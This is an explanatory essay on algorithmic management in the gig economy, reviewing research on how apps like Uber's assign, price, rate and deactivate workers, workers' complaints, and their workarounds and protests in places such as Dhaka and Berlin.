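# Algorithmic management in the gig economy and workers' aversion to AI managers

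## How an app manages a worker, and what resistance to it could mean

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do some or all of a human manager's job, which includes assigning, pricing, monitoring and evaluating work, and rewarding or disciplining workers. It is most visible on gig platforms such as Uber, Lyft and Upwork, which match people to short paid jobs through apps or websites and usually treat them as self-employed. A driver can work for one of these companies for years without meeting a boss. Many gig workers dislike being managed this way and some fight it, but it is harder to establish why. They may object to taking orders from a machine, or to the pay, secrecy and weak rights of appeal that have so far accompanied it.

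The term "algorithmic management" comes from Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015), in *Working with Machines*, a study of Uber and Lyft drivers in the United States. They applied it to "software algorithms that assume managerial functions" and to the institutional devices that support those algorithms, so it also covers rules that people at the company chose, such as a minimum rate of accepted jobs. The researchers interviewed 21 drivers in 13 cities and checked their accounts against interviews with 12 passengers, 128 forum posts and 132 company documents. Only two of the drivers worked full time, and their average experience was about five months, so the study mostly describes new, part-time drivers. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines the practice as software, with or without AI, that automates managers' traditional tasks. Its survey of over 6,000 firms in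 six countries found such tools already common in most of those countries. An AI manager is therefore any software system that holds authority over a worker, whether it runs on fixed rules, a trained model or a language model.

### One trip, from offer to dismissal

In *Algorithms at Work*, Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020) reviewed research from several disciplines and sorted employers' uses of algorithms into six mechanisms of control. Employers direct workers by restricting and recommending, evaluate them by recording and rating, and discipline them by replacing and rewarding. A ride-hailing driver encounters all six in an ordinary week, and most of them within a single trip.

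The trip begins with an offer, which a taxi dispatcher would once have made. According to Uber, the app in 2014 sent each request to the closest driver, who had 15 seconds to accept. Drivers could not browse other requests and could refuse only by letting the time run out. This is an example of restricting, in which the software displays only certain information and permits only certain actions. Uber's current driver guide describes two kinds of offer. An exclusive request goes to one driver for a limited time, while a Trip Radar request, available in most US cities, goes to several drivers who can each ask for the job.

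The time limit replaces a supervisor pressing for a quick answer. One driver told Lee and colleagues that the map zoomed in so closely on the pickup point that anyone new to the area would struggle to judge the trip in the roughly 12 seconds allowed. The software also counts refusals, as a supervisor might have. This is an example of recording, the continuous collection of detailed data on what workers do. Uber calculates a driver's acceptance rate from the last 100 exclusive requests. In 2014, drivers with a low rate could lose their accounts. Uber's current rules do not list a low rate among the common reasons for losing access, and drivers with one now mainly lose status and bonuses.

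The app also sets the pay for each trip, as a manager might set piece rates. In 2014, Uber's app paid a standard fare that rose when demand exceeded supply, and it coloured busy areas on the map to draw drivers to them. Kellogg and colleagues call this recommending, meaning suggestions designed to prompt the choice the employer prefers. Uber has since changed the system in much of the United States. According to its *More transparency with Upfront Fares* (2025), drivers there now see an estimated fare and the destination before they accept a trip, but the company no longer posts rates per mile and minute, and the fare can depend on factors such as demand at the destination. Older findings about hidden destinations no longer hold where this system operates. *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026) reports a suit in Amsterdam over this kind of pricing, on behalf of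 drivers in seven European countries. It includes a claim that affected UK drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021.

The app then gives the route, as a dispatcher or an experienced colleague might. This is also a recommendation, and a fairly mild one. Under Upfront Fares, a driver who knows a shorter way can take it and will typically keep the full fare. A driver who deliberately lengthens the trip risks losing their account, since Uber treats that as fraud. The phone also monitors how the driver drives. Uber's *Understanding why drivers and delivery people can lose access to their accounts* lists sensor data showing unusually high speeding among the grounds for action.

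After each trip the passenger rates the driver out of five stars, and these ratings replace a manager's appraisal. Uber averages a US driver's last 500 ratings, leaving out those it attributes to causes beyond the driver's control, and compares the result with a minimum for the city. In slides for Minnesota's labour department, Uber (2023) put that minimum at 4.5 for Minneapolis–St Paul. Rating is the mechanism that involves the least automated judgement, because passengers supply the opinions and software filters them, averages them and applies a cut-off. A driver who resents a low score may well resent the passengers. Cameron and Rahman (2022), in *Expanding the Locus of Resistance*, argue that gig workers face closer monitoring than other service workers, from the algorithm and customers together, and that this monitoring affects their future work.

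Apps use incentives in place of a manager who hands out bonuses, promotions and better shifts. Uber (2026) describes status tiers based on points, acceptance and cancellation rates, and a safe-driving score. Drivers in the Gold tier earn 5% more on most ride types than drivers in the lowest tier would earn for the same trip, and they receive more exclusive requests. Rewarding drivers this way gives them a reason not to decline many jobs, even though they are free to decline any one of them.

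The last step, which most trips never reach, is deactivation, the suspension or closing of the worker's account. It works as a dismissal and belongs to the mechanism that Kellogg and colleagues call replacing. Sources disagree about how much of it is automated. In *Putting Fairness in the Driver’s Seat* (2026), Uber calls deactivations rare and promises that a person evaluates every appeal. In *The Gig Trap* (2025), Human Rights Watch describes appeals that end with call-centre staff who have little power to reverse anything. In its 2023 survey of 127 platform workers in Texas, 40 reported at least one deactivation, and nearly half of those said the platform had eventually cleared them. The sample was not random, so the proportions cannot be generalized to all gig workers. The Business Index's *Uber Fined $966 Million for Letting Algorithms Fire Drivers* (2026), a newsletter item, reports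 a penalty under European data protection law in a case about 126 drivers.

### What sets gig work apart

Software schedules and monitors employees too, but most gig workers are legally self-employed. In the United States this generally leaves them without a minimum wage, overtime pay or unemployment insurance, yet the platforms that Human Rights Watch studied set pay without negotiation. In exchange, drivers choose their own hours, which they value. Lee and colleagues were surprised at how little control over job assignment their drivers wanted, and suggested that the freedom to choose when and where to work made up for not having that control.

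Drivers also have hardly anyone at the company to talk to. According to *Algorithmic Management Reimagined For Workers and By Workers* (Zhang, Boltz and colleagues, 2022), Uber had about 26,900 employees and at least 3.9 million drivers in 2018, or roughly 145 drivers for every employee, including engineers and lawyers. This is a problem when a case needs judgement. At night, some women in the 2015 study declined male passengers who had no photograph, and the software counted those refusals like any others. Drivers who emailed the company to explain a justified refusal often got no reply.

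Gig work is easy to enter. In 2014 an applicant for Uber or Lyft needed to be over 21, with a licence, a car in good condition and a clean background check, and then watched a short video orientation. Easy entry makes each worker simple to replace. It also complicates research, because people who would hate working for an app can stay away or leave early, and those who remain may mind it less than the general public would. But financial need keeps some people in work they detest.

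Finally, the platform has far more information than the worker. It holds everyone's requests, fares and locations, while a driver sees little beyond the offers on one phone. Rosenblat and Stark (2016), in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, concluded from nine months of research on Uber drivers that this imbalance was fundamental to the company's control over them.

### Two objections that look alike

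In research on work, resistance means anything workers do to escape, bend or change the control over them, from declining jobs or running two apps at once to going on strike. Kellogg and colleagues note that workers also resisted earlier forms of control, sabotaging machinery on assembly lines and meeting bureaucratic rules with cynicism and token compliance. Since workers have resisted human supervisors and paper rulebooks too, drivers' resistance to an app is by itself weak evidence of their attitude to machines.

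Aversion to AI managers, in the strict sense, means disliking or rejecting a managerial decision because a machine made it, when the pay, rules and outcome would be the same under a human manager. Objection to terms means disliking a system's pay, secrecy, surveillance or lack of appeal, which a worker would also dislike under a human manager. For example, a driver might lose her account over a false complaint and be unable to get a hearing. If she would be just as angry at a clerk who closed the account on the same evidence and refused to listen, she objects to the terms. If she would be less angry at the clerk, the difference is aversion to the AI manager.

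Psychologists use a third term, algorithm aversion, for reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice or forecast even when the algorithm performs at least as well as a person. Findings about advice may not apply to a manager's orders, because only advice leaves the decision to the person receiving it. One driver in the 2015 study ignored the map of high-fare areas because he had lived in the city for 35 years. This resembles algorithm aversion, but he may have been right to ignore the map, since other drivers found that the higher fare had disappeared by the time they arrived.

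Four combinations of manager and terms are possible:

| | Good terms | Bad terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Human manager** | A dispatcher assigns jobs at a steady, known wage, explains decisions and hears complaints | A dispatcher changes pay without explanation, watches constantly and dismisses people without a hearing |
| **Algorithm** | An app assigns jobs under a published pay rule, gives reasons, and a person with power to reverse its decisions reviews them | An app sets pay by an undisclosed formula, tracks the worker and closes accounts with little chance of appeal |

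Comparing the two rows within one column isolates aversion to AI managers, and comparing the two columns within one row isolates objection to the terms. Judging by their critics' evidence, most gig platforms fall only in the bottom-right cell. Suppose that drivers there score their dissatisfaction six points higher than they would under a good human manager, and that the effects of the machine and the terms simply add up. All six points could be due to the machine, all six to the terms, or three to each. Interviewing ten thousand more drivers in the same cell would measure the total more precisely but wouldn't show how it splits.

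Workers' histories seldom show whether they object to the app or to the terms of the work, because the manager and the terms tend to change together. Human Rights Watch's *Algorithms of Exploitation* (2026) describes Apraham, a 74-year-old driver in Beirut who had a salary, commission and a company vehicle at a car service until it closed in 2015. He then drove his own car for Uber, with no steady salary, so both his manager and his terms changed at once. He recalled that Uber paid well at first and that fares fell as more drivers joined. This hints that the terms bothered him more than the app did, though it is one man's recollection.

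The bottom row does contain some variety. Kellogg and colleagues cite a comparison of platforms for small online tasks in which Amazon's Mechanical Turk kept workers constantly on call, while CloudFactory, offering similar work, let them choose their hours more freely. Law can also change the terms while the app stays in place. Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2026) makes the rules an enforceable part of the driver's contract in that state, gives drivers 30 days to appeal and, in normal circumstances, commits Uber to a final answer within 14 days. Such comparisons can show how much the terms matter but not how much the machine does, because none includes a human manager.

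Asking workers what they would prefer has a similar limit. In design sessions run by Zhang and colleagues, drivers wanted clearer information, a say in incentives and ways to pool their data, all of which would change the terms of the work but keep the software. But the researchers had asked them to design technology, so they were unlikely to ask for a human boss.

Objections to the machine and objections to the terms are also sometimes hard to tell apart. Kellogg and colleagues give three reasons why algorithms are opaque: companies keep them secret, most workers lack the technical knowledge to understand them, and even specialists cannot explain some machine-learning models. A human manager can be just as secretive as a company, so resentment of secrecy is an objection to the terms. Resentment of a model that nobody can explain is harder to classify, because the opacity comes from the machine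 but might disappear with a simpler one. The machine and the terms may also interact. If a pay cut hurts more when there is no one to argue with, for example, the simple sum above would be wrong.

The kinds of evidence differ in what they can show. Interviews and forum posts give workers' reasons, but the results depend on how researchers select posts and word questions. *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management* started from about 980,000 posts on a drivers' forum and narrowed them to 21,047 that contained both a word for algorithmic management and a word for resistance, such as "strike". Its interviewers asked what drivers disliked about Uber's algorithms but asked no matching question about human bosses. Platform records show what very large numbers of workers did, though seldom why. Field experiments, which randomly assign treatments to people doing real paid work, can isolate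 the effect of a single change in pay, information or management. Laboratory and scenario experiments can fill all four cells of the table, but their participants have little to lose. Surveys indicate how widespread an objection is, and job-choice studies measure the extra pay people need before they accept a manager they object to. Court cases can force companies to disclose how a system worked and what its human reviewers did, though the workers who sue are unlikely to be typical.

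## What gig workers say is wrong with being managed by an algorithm

Seven complaints recur when researchers interview gig workers or read their forums. Workers say that the rules are secret and keep changing, that pay is unpredictable, and that nobody with any power will hear an appeal. They object to constant monitoring and to how much customers' ratings count. Many also say that the company treats them as numbers and that the independence it promised them is false. Most of these complaints would probably remain if a human manager imposed the same terms, but this is an inference from how each complaint arises, because the main studies did not include people doing the same job under a human manager.

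Most of the detail comes from four studies. *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark) uses about 1,350 items collected from five Uber drivers' forums between December 2014 and September 2015, and interviews with seven drivers. *You Can't Pick Up a Phone and Talk To Someone*, a study of Uber in Australia, uses 2,183 forum posts containing words that suggested disgruntlement or protest, and interviews with 21 drivers between December 2016 and March 2017. In *The Invisible Cage* (2021), Rahman drew on more than three years of interviews, documents and observation as a registered user of a freelance platform. *Uber structure's managerial algorithmic communication and drivers' health issues* is based on life-story interviews with 50 Uber drivers in France between November 2019 and October 2020. All this fieldwork is at least five years old, and the apps have changed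 since.

### Secret rules that keep changing

The platform in Rahman's study deliberately hid how it scored freelancers. Under its original five-star system, nearly everyone had an almost perfect rating, so the ratings did little to help clients choose. The platform then introduced a score with an undisclosed formula, as Rahman explains in the Marxist Sociology Blog's *Opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (2021). When a project ended, some freelancers' scores rose, some stayed the same, and others fell although the freelancers knew of nothing wrong with the work. Even the most successful freelancers could not explain the changes. One compared the score to a grade in a class with unknown criteria and asked, "how are you supposed to improve?" Freelancers who thought they had worked out the formula struggled to confirm it, because the algorithm had changed or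 had treated other people differently.

Uber drivers also complained that the company's written rules kept changing. Jason, a driver in Raleigh, North Carolina, told Rosenblat and Stark that he would open the app to find new terms, which he had to accept before he could drive. He said Uber's commission went from 20% to 28% when it added a service for larger vehicles. Workers' own tactics may prompt some of the changes. *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (Dasgupta et al., 2026) argues that platforms continually adapt their systems to what workers do to get round them.

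Workers would also resent a human manager who rated them on secret criteria and changed them without notice. The freelancers' reactions fit this reading, since they varied with how much each person depended on the platform for work and whether their score had dropped. This suggests that the threat to their income was a large part of the problem.

However, software makes secrecy easier to maintain. Staff can watch a human manager, compare notes and ask direct questions, but a freelancer on a large marketplace may only notice that fewer invitations arrive. Wang (2026) points out in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* that the cause could be clients' preferences, falling demand, a change to the freelancer's profile or an intervention by the platform, and that the worker may see only the result. If a freelancer gradually becomes less visible across many searches, there is also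 no single decision to dispute. European Union rules require platforms to explain their main ranking criteria, but let them withhold details that would help people game the system. The platform Rahman studied adopted secrecy because people were gaming its system.

### Pay that drivers cannot predict

Surge pricing, which raises fares in busy areas, divided Uber drivers more clearly than any other topic in 2015. The surge rate depended on the passenger's location, so a driver waiting in an area marked at 3.5 times the normal fare could receive a request from a neighboring area at 1.5 times. A surge could also end because so many drivers had gone to the area. Uber also sent forecasts of high demand, worded much like its announcements of measured demand. One driver asked why the company had promised the biggest night of the year "when everything is dead". A support worker replied that forecasts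 based on earlier years could never be completely accurate.

Before Uber introduced Upfront Fares, drivers accepted trips without knowing the fare or destination. Jason said he might drive 15 minutes to take someone half a mile. The minimum fare in Savannah, Georgia, was then $5. Uber took a $1 fee and at least 20% of the rest, leaving the driver at most $3.20 before fuel and other costs. In France, Reda complained about long unpaid drives to pick up passengers, such as one from the edge of Paris to Versailles.

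When Uber cut its rates, it showed drivers graphs in which lower fares led to more trips and higher hourly earnings. Drivers called this "Uber math" and said they had to work longer to earn the same amount. Their complaints show that they distrusted Uber's claims, but only pay records can establish whether they were right.

Drivers who complained about low fares and sudden cuts were objecting to their terms of work, and they would hardly have accepted those terms from a human manager. Surge pricing is a harder case, because only software can practically reprice every neighbourhood from minute to minute. But drivers were annoyed that they could not count on the advertised price, and an unreliable promise from a human dispatcher would have annoyed them too. Some enjoyed the uncertainty. Forum users posted screenshots of high surge rates, and one wrote of "dreamin' of surge". Halim, a driver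 in France, likened the job to a video game in which he chased higher prices. Another French driver, Mamadou, found himself checking prices late on Saturday nights when he was not working.

### Nobody to appeal to

Helene, also in France, discovered at an airport that Uber had suspended her. A passenger had reported that her car had no seat belts, but they had just slipped slightly out of view. Nobody asked her about it first. She telephoned, sent photographs and got her account back four hours later. According to the French study, a passenger's report normally triggers a suspension or a warning, and the driver then has to prove the report wrong.

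Disputing a decision can be slow. An Australian driver described emailing an overseas support centre and getting pasted replies that did not answer the question. After four or five rounds, the case reached someone in Melbourne, who expressed regret but changed nothing. Of the 21 Australian interviewees, only one persisted until satisfied. American drivers suspected that software wrote the first replies by picking out keywords. They nicknamed the support staff "Uber's robots" and typed "escalate to manager" into their messages, hoping to reach someone senior. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a paper on app workers in India, describes one-line notices of a "policy violation" without evidence, and appeals that take several taps to find and have unclear deadlines.

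Human staff often failed these drivers. Call-centre workers followed scripts and had no authority. Nathan, who represented an association of French drivers, met company representatives who told him that headquarters in California made the decisions. Much of the drivers' anger is therefore about how the company organised its staff, which is an objection to the terms they work under.

It is less clear whether drivers want a fair hearing or specifically a human one. Rosenblat and Stark argued for a company representative who understands the work and has the power to settle disputes. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* proposes a remedy that relies more on software. Workers would get a notice that cites the rule, shows time-stamped evidence and has an appeal button on the same screen, although the sample design also names a person handling the case. Workers would show aversion to AI managers in the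 strict sense if they rejected a prompt and accurate automated appeal because no person had heard it, but the workers in these studies had no such appeal available.

### Monitoring and customers' ratings

Gig workers have mixed views on monitoring. Sarah, a driver in Seattle, liked that Uber recorded every route because it stopped drivers from cheating passengers with detours. In *Good Gig, Bad Gig*, Wood, Graham and colleagues (2019) studied two large online freelancing platforms that logged keystrokes and mouse movements and took pictures of workers' screens. Freelancers often welcomed this because the platforms guaranteed payment for monitored hours, so clients could not refuse to pay.

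Resentment grew where the company used the records against workers and gave them no equivalent. Workers gathered their own evidence, unpaid. Larry, who drove near Austin, Texas, lost about half of one fare after a passenger claimed he had taken an inefficient route. His dashboard camera showed the passenger directing him turn by turn, and Uber restored the money. Other drivers kept logs of their trips. Soumaya, in France, learned to take photographs and screenshots immediately and to stop accepting rides until Uber had settled the dispute.

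Freelancers would probably find all-day screen monitoring harder to bear from a human supervisor than from software. Wang cites a 2026 survey of 3,830 platform workers in 15 EU countries in which 43% faced a combination of surveillance, competitive incentives and limited freedom. The survey used a convenience sample, and the figure measures how many people worked under such control, not how many objected to it.

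Ratings also caused anxiety. In 2015 an Uber driver needed an average of about 4.6 out of five to stay active, depending on the city. Many passengers did not know that four stars counted as a fail, and some drivers put up signs to tell them. Passengers could not rate the app separately from the driver, so drivers could take the blame for the app's faults. Drivers said their averages fell even when they had changed nothing, and they could not get a rating removed when they thought it was unfair. To protect their scores, they handed out bottled water and phone chargers and tried to guess whether each passenger wanted to talk.

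Employers used customers' opinions before apps existed. According to *Expanding the Locus of Resistance*, managers traditionally combined customer feedback with their own observations, whereas platforms now use algorithms to turn the feedback into an evaluation in real time. A manager who knew that a passenger had been drunk could ignore the complaint. Rahman told Kellogg Insight that in a traditional workplace, a worker with a bad customer "can at least talk to a manager". The grievance is about the lack of discretion, so it would shrink under a human who used judgement but remain under one who dismissed everybody rated below 4.6 without exception. Software can supply a little discretion too, as when Uber leaves out some ratings under its current practice.

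### False independence and being treated as a number

Uber's advertising promised drivers "total control" and the chance to be their own boss, but none of the drivers Rosenblat and Stark interviewed thought of themselves as entrepreneurs because of Uber. Ron, who drove in New Jersey and New York, could not see how the company could call a trip his choice and then penalize him for refusing it. Uber also offered some drivers guaranteed hourly earnings. To qualify, they typically had to accept 90% of requests, complete a trip every hour, stay online for at least 50 minutes of each hour and keep a high rating, which amounted to working a shift. Amine, in France, said drivers had all the disadvantages of independent contractors while remaining subordinate to the company.

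A human boss can also call people self-employed while dictating their work, but software helps make the claim of independence believable because nobody appears to be giving orders. Uber's founder, Travis Kalanick, said of surge fares, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." Drivers who receive a suggestion or a forecast from an app may find it harder to identify when someone managed them.

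Of the workers' complaints, feeling like a number comes closest to an objection to the machine itself. Bassim, a French driver and trade unionist, described the job as endlessly tapping a screen between drop-offs. Matthew met people from all over the world but felt lonely, because few rides lasted longer than half an hour and many passengers were on the phone. Mahfoud had been a luxury chauffeur before he drove for Uber, and felt that he had "gone down a level". Some of this would come with driving strangers around under any manager. But the French study also argues that the software cannot make sense of the irregular situations that constantly arise in transport work, and that drivers suffer because it treats them as routine. A rigid clerk would do the same, but a sympathetic dispatcher would not, and no app in these studies offered an equivalent to one.

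The French drivers linked this to their health. According to the study, all of them had experienced mental and physical problems at work, especially when they depended entirely on the platform. This is weaker evidence about algorithms than it sounds, because one interview question was worded as if drivers had developed exhaustion or illness since joining Uber, part of the fieldwork fell during the pandemic, and the study had no comparison group of taxi drivers. The drivers' own accounts often point to insecurity, and a human manager with the same power to cut off their earnings would have worried them just as much. Yasser bought his car with savings because he had heard that Uber could suspend a driver who still had a loan to repay. Solene said that she could not have managed without her husband's income.

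Having a faceless manager may also make workers less angry. *You Can't Pick Up a Phone and Talk To Someone* argues that drivers rarely protested together because they could see no opponent behind the app's constraints, and so came to regard them as facts of life. One interviewee called Uber "a horrible company" but said it was entitled to do what it did. If this is right, some drivers would fight harder against a human who imposed the same terms.

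### Workers who are content with an app

The best-documented contrary case comes from Wood and colleagues, who interviewed 107 online freelancers in the Philippines, Malaysia, Vietnam, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa between September 2014 and December 2015, and surveyed 679 workers in Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. The freelancers did everything from data entry to skilled writing. Mark, in Kenya, was glad to have no supervisor "yelling at you". In the survey, 72% could choose or change the order of their tasks and 74% could choose or change their methods. The researchers attributed this freedom to the platforms leaving workers alone until the client rated the finished product, whereas a call centre measures each step of the work.

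The same workers' freedom also had drawbacks. More than half lost sleep, since many clients lived in distant time zones, and 60% worked to tight deadlines. James, in Kenya, worked 78 hours a week at about $3.50 an hour. On average, survey respondents spent 16 unpaid hours a week looking for work. The researchers attributed much of this to an oversupply of workers, which let clients dictate the pace. Clients' direct demands determined how fast 80% of respondents worked, so much of the pressure on these freelancers came from human bosses of a kind.

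Couriers at Wolt, a food-delivery platform, were positive about the job in *Working with Wolt* (Kusk and Bossen, 2022). The first author worked as a courier during six months of observation and talked to other couriers. Wolt managed couriers through an app but imposed no penalties or pay reductions, and human support staff helped when the app could not. Kusk and Bossen called this "lenient algorithmic management". Their finding suggests that workers can accept an algorithm when the terms are milder, although Wolt couriers may also differ from Uber drivers in ways unrelated to the app or its terms.

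Other evidence on Wolt is divided. Hyvönen's Finnish thesis (2021) also found couriers positive about the support service. Three couriers in Denmark, Germany and Slovakia told AlgorithmWatch, for its article *Wolt*, that they could reach support easily. But a British student who delivered for the company in Copenhagen wrote in *A cycle of struggles in Copenhagen* (Notes from Below, 2020) that he had wrongly expected to escape the exploitation he knew from the UK. A Nordic Council of Ministers report (2024) on Wolt and two other delivery companies in Denmark and Norway described the work as physically demanding and mentally exhausting. Wolt says that about 6% of couriers rate their satisfaction at one or two out of five. If the answers are representative, that is more than 15,000 of its 260,000 active couriers. The company has changed the app since Kusk and Bossen's study, adding maps of demand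 in 2025.

### What interviews and forums can and cannot show

These studies show how a system produces a grievance and how workers interpret what happens to them. Helene's case is enough to show that Uber could suspend a driver on a passenger's word, and a few drivers' reports are enough to explain why a surge vanished on arrival. The studies cannot show how common a grievance is. The Australian researchers selected posts for their discontented vocabulary, so the proportion of discontented posts in their collection cannot be used to estimate discontent among drivers in general. In the French study, the first contact was the general secretary of a drivers' union, 22 of the 50 interviewees belonged to unions, and about ten came forward through a blog that published drivers' testimonies. Rosenblat and Stark warned that forum users might hold stronger opinions than other drivers or have gone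 online because something had gone wrong.

Samples can miss both contented and discontented people. Interviews with current drivers leave out those who quit in disgust, and Uber's own figures show that only slightly more than half of the American drivers who joined in 2013 were still active about a year later. Some French drivers were afraid to talk in case Uber suspended them. FAOS's *Working time patterns on digital platforms* (2025) describes six years of data from Wolt in Denmark, which show that most couriers work only sporadically or for a limited period. These couriers have less at stake and less reason to join a forum. The literature may lean the same way as the forums, since Bellesia judged in *Algorithms and their Affordances* (2023) that it had mostly emphasised the harm algorithms do to freelancers.

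Recent work has recruited workers outside the forums. *Ghostcrafting AI* (2025) is an ethnography of people in Bangladesh who do paid tasks for AI systems, such as labelling images, cleaning data and moderating content. Its researchers spent eight months between May 2024 and August 2025 at seven sites in Dhaka and Jashore. They found participants through flyers, charities and computer-training centres, where the researchers could also watch classes. This avoids the forums' bias towards people with a grievance, but the study required at least six months' experience, so it excluded anyone who tried the work and soon gave it up.

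De Jong, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding, Challenging, and Demystifying Perceptions of Gig Worker Vulnerabilities*, recruited 236 online workers through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They asked the workers to respond to five favourable statements about gig work that the researchers considered myths, for example that gig workers are free from monitoring or enjoy typical labour rights. Of these workers, 227 agreed with at least one statement, so ordinary online workers seem to have a more favourable view of gig work than forum posts would suggest. The researchers attribute this to ignorance of hidden harms. That explanation is convincing for the statement on legal rights but less so for the one on flexible hours, since workers who agree with it may be describing their own jobs accurately.

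In the Australian interviews, the quoted drivers mostly blame Uber, while the researchers attribute the drivers' resignation to management by algorithm. The researchers had no comparison group managed by humans, so they could not check this. *The App as a Boss?* compared self-employed riders at Deliveroo with employed riders at Foodora, but an app managed both groups, so that study also lacked a human-managed group.

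## What gig workers do about it: workarounds, protest and consent

Gig workers' resistance to algorithmic management ranges from ignoring a request to suing the company. Their behaviour is a useful check on what they tell interviewers, because a driver who declines a trip loses the fare, which a driver who only complains about it does not. But one act can have several motives, and researchers disagree about whether some of the most common workarounds oppose the platform or help it.

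### From declined jobs to lawsuits

Declining a job is the least conspicuous tactic. *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management* reports one Uber driver's account of refusing pickups at a particular bar because of the people who came out of it. The paper also draws on a forum where one driver urged others not to make extra stops for passengers on cheap shared rides. Another said a low acceptance rate would bring "intimidating emails" but probably not deactivation, unless Uber had some further complaint.

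Cancelling an accepted job is riskier, and sometimes it costs the passenger money. One driver on a forum was pleased whenever a passenger phoned to correct the pickup point, because the driver could then watch the passenger from a distance, cancel after five minutes and collect the no-show fee. It is hard to call this a protest against the platform, since the passenger paid the fee.

Other workarounds give the software misleading information. Uber's destination filter let drivers receive only trips in the direction of a chosen destination, but they could use it only twice a day. One driver said a use counted only if the filter was still on at the destination, and avoided the limit by switching it off a few minutes before arriving. *Expanding the Locus of Resistance* cites ride-hailing drivers who paid friends to request rides from them, which raised their acceptance rates, and Amazon delivery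 drivers who hung their phones in trees near distribution centres to appear closer. The forum posts date from 2015 to 2021, and Uber has changed the app since, so some of these tricks may no longer work.

Many drivers also use several apps, so that no single company can cut off their whole income. A coordinated log-off needs more organisation. Drivers in one area can switch off their apps together, let the software register a shortage, and log back in once surge pricing has raised the fare. But each driver is tempted to log in early and take the first good fare, and drivers outside the group can end the shortage by turning up. *Contesting Algorithmic Systems*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, makes the general point that workers have little or no leverage when there are too many of them for the work available, though it suggests that taking shifts can help. The law may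 be another obstacle. *A global analysis of worker protest in digital labour platforms* (Bessa, Joyce and colleagues, 2022) notes that many countries restrict collective bargaining by the self-employed, often under rules meant to stop businesses from fixing prices.

Some drivers arrange rides with their passengers outside the app, which deprives the platform of its commission. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *How Uber drivers revolt against algorithmic management*, the accounting researcher Emma McDaid found that many Uber drivers were starting private transport businesses for customers they had met through the app.

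Many of these tactics depend on rules the company does not publish, so drivers pool what they learn. *The Uber Game* analysed 9,355 threads from a large international forum for Uber drivers, using software to sort them by topic and pick out characteristic phrases. It likens the drivers' resistance to a game whose rules they discover as they play. The most profitable discoveries may not appear on such forums. One driver interviewed for the 2026 study said people shared them only in private groups, because the companies read the public ones.

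Workers challenge the company openly through strikes, demonstrations and lawsuits, and some also build their own organisations. In 2021 one driver took part in a study run through an app from the Driver's Seat Cooperative, which let drivers extract the data Uber collected about them. The driver hoped to prove how much they earned and how badly Uber exploited them.

Workers have more room to resist at some points in a job than at others. *Expanding the Locus of Resistance* draws on 189 interviews and three years of participant observation at a ride-hailing company and a freelance platform. It found that workers had the most freedom before a task began, when customers could do little to monitor them. Once the customer was present, and later when a rating was due, workers used subtler tactics such as steering the conversation or asking for a good score. Jiang and Alizadeh analyzed 22 interviews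 with Uber drivers and found a similar pattern in how drivers responded to the software. Drivers acted in advance against monitoring but could only react to decisions the app imposed.

### Why some drivers resist and others do not

*How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management*, published in *Information Systems Research* in 2026, argues that drivers who feel constrained have to find the means to resist, whereas earlier research tended to assume that any of them could. The researchers collected about 980,000 forum posts, then removed duplicates and more than 540,000 other posts, mostly short replies. They searched the rest for words about management and resistance, and found 21,047 posts. Software sorted these into 150 topics, except for 9,566 that fitted none, and the researchers read representative posts from each topic. They also conducted 22 interviews with 18 American drivers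 between October 2021 and December 2022, and asked a panel of 15 drivers to criticise their draft conclusions. They used 275 sets of release notes and 167 videos made for drivers to follow changes in the app.

The study sorts what drivers do into three practices:

- **Self-optimising** means seeking an advantage inside the system, for example by accepting jobs selectively or exploiting a loophole.
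- **Distancing** means becoming less dependent on one platform.
- **Confronting** means openly challenging the company's decisions or rules, through complaints or collective protest.

Martin Adam, one of the authors, explained in University of Göttingen's *When the algorithm becomes the boss* that before drivers can do these things, they need to work out how the algorithm behaves, create alternatives such as accounts on other platforms, or acquire ways to make themselves heard, such as records, contacts and allies. Drivers have very unequal access to all of these. A driver outside the private groups may never hear about a profitable trick, and one in a town with a single platform cannot switch. Adam therefore warns against treating a lack of resistance as consent.

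One full-time driver, who worked for Uber from 2015 to 2021, moved from one of these practices to another. At first he did not mind that the app hid destinations, because he earned enough. Then fares fell, and he became frustrated. He learned from other drivers to wait offline where he expected a surge and turn on the app once it began, which for a time brought in a decent income. Uber then changed the system. Surges failed to appear, or he could not see them, and no other tactic he found worked. He trained for a different job and stopped driving. He objected to the secrecy only after his pay got worse, which suggests that he minded his terms more than the software.

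Adam describes this kind of contest as a game of cat and mouse, and thinks confrontation can have more lasting effects if it changes regulations or institutions. Dasgupta et al., who conducted 37 interviews with platform managers, are more pessimistic. They conclude that platforms close the gaps workers find, which makes the workers "unwitting contributors to their own control" and may leave less room for later workarounds.

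The 2026 study cannot show how many drivers resist, because it searched for posts about resistance and recruited some interviewees through drivers' organisations such as Rideshare Drivers United.

### Dhaka, Berlin and Lagos

Lata (2025), in *Algorithmic control and resistance in the gig economy*, studied drivers for Uber and a local rival, Pathao, in Dhaka, Bangladesh, through 27 interviews and a focus group in June and July 2023. Lata highlights a tactic called *khep*, an informal contract ride. The driver asks the passenger to cancel the booking and pay less than the app's price in person, and the two may swap phone numbers for future trips. Uber usually took 25% of the fare, so both sides could gain. On a 400-taka trip, for example, the driver would keep 300 taka after commission. If the passenger paid 350 taka directly, each would be 50 taka better off.

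Drivers in Dhaka could not legally form a union, because the law treats them as independent contractors. They set up an association in 2019, after robbers murdered a driver, and ran it through social media. It had more success with the government than with Uber. The transport authority had ruled that a driver could work for only one ride-hailing company, which threatened drivers' workaround of using several apps. According to a former member, two to three thousand people protested outside the press club during the pandemic, and the authority dropped the rule. Uber later began to show drivers the destination and payment method before they accepted a trip, but the association's leaders said the company had not negotiated on any of their demands.

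Uber drivers in Berlin use different tactics because of German taxi law. They work for subcontracting firms, usually on commission, and must return to their firm's base between jobs. They avoid the return trip by taking well-timed breaks, changing direction or switching the app off and on. Uber probably tolerates this, since the rule costs both the company and the drivers money.

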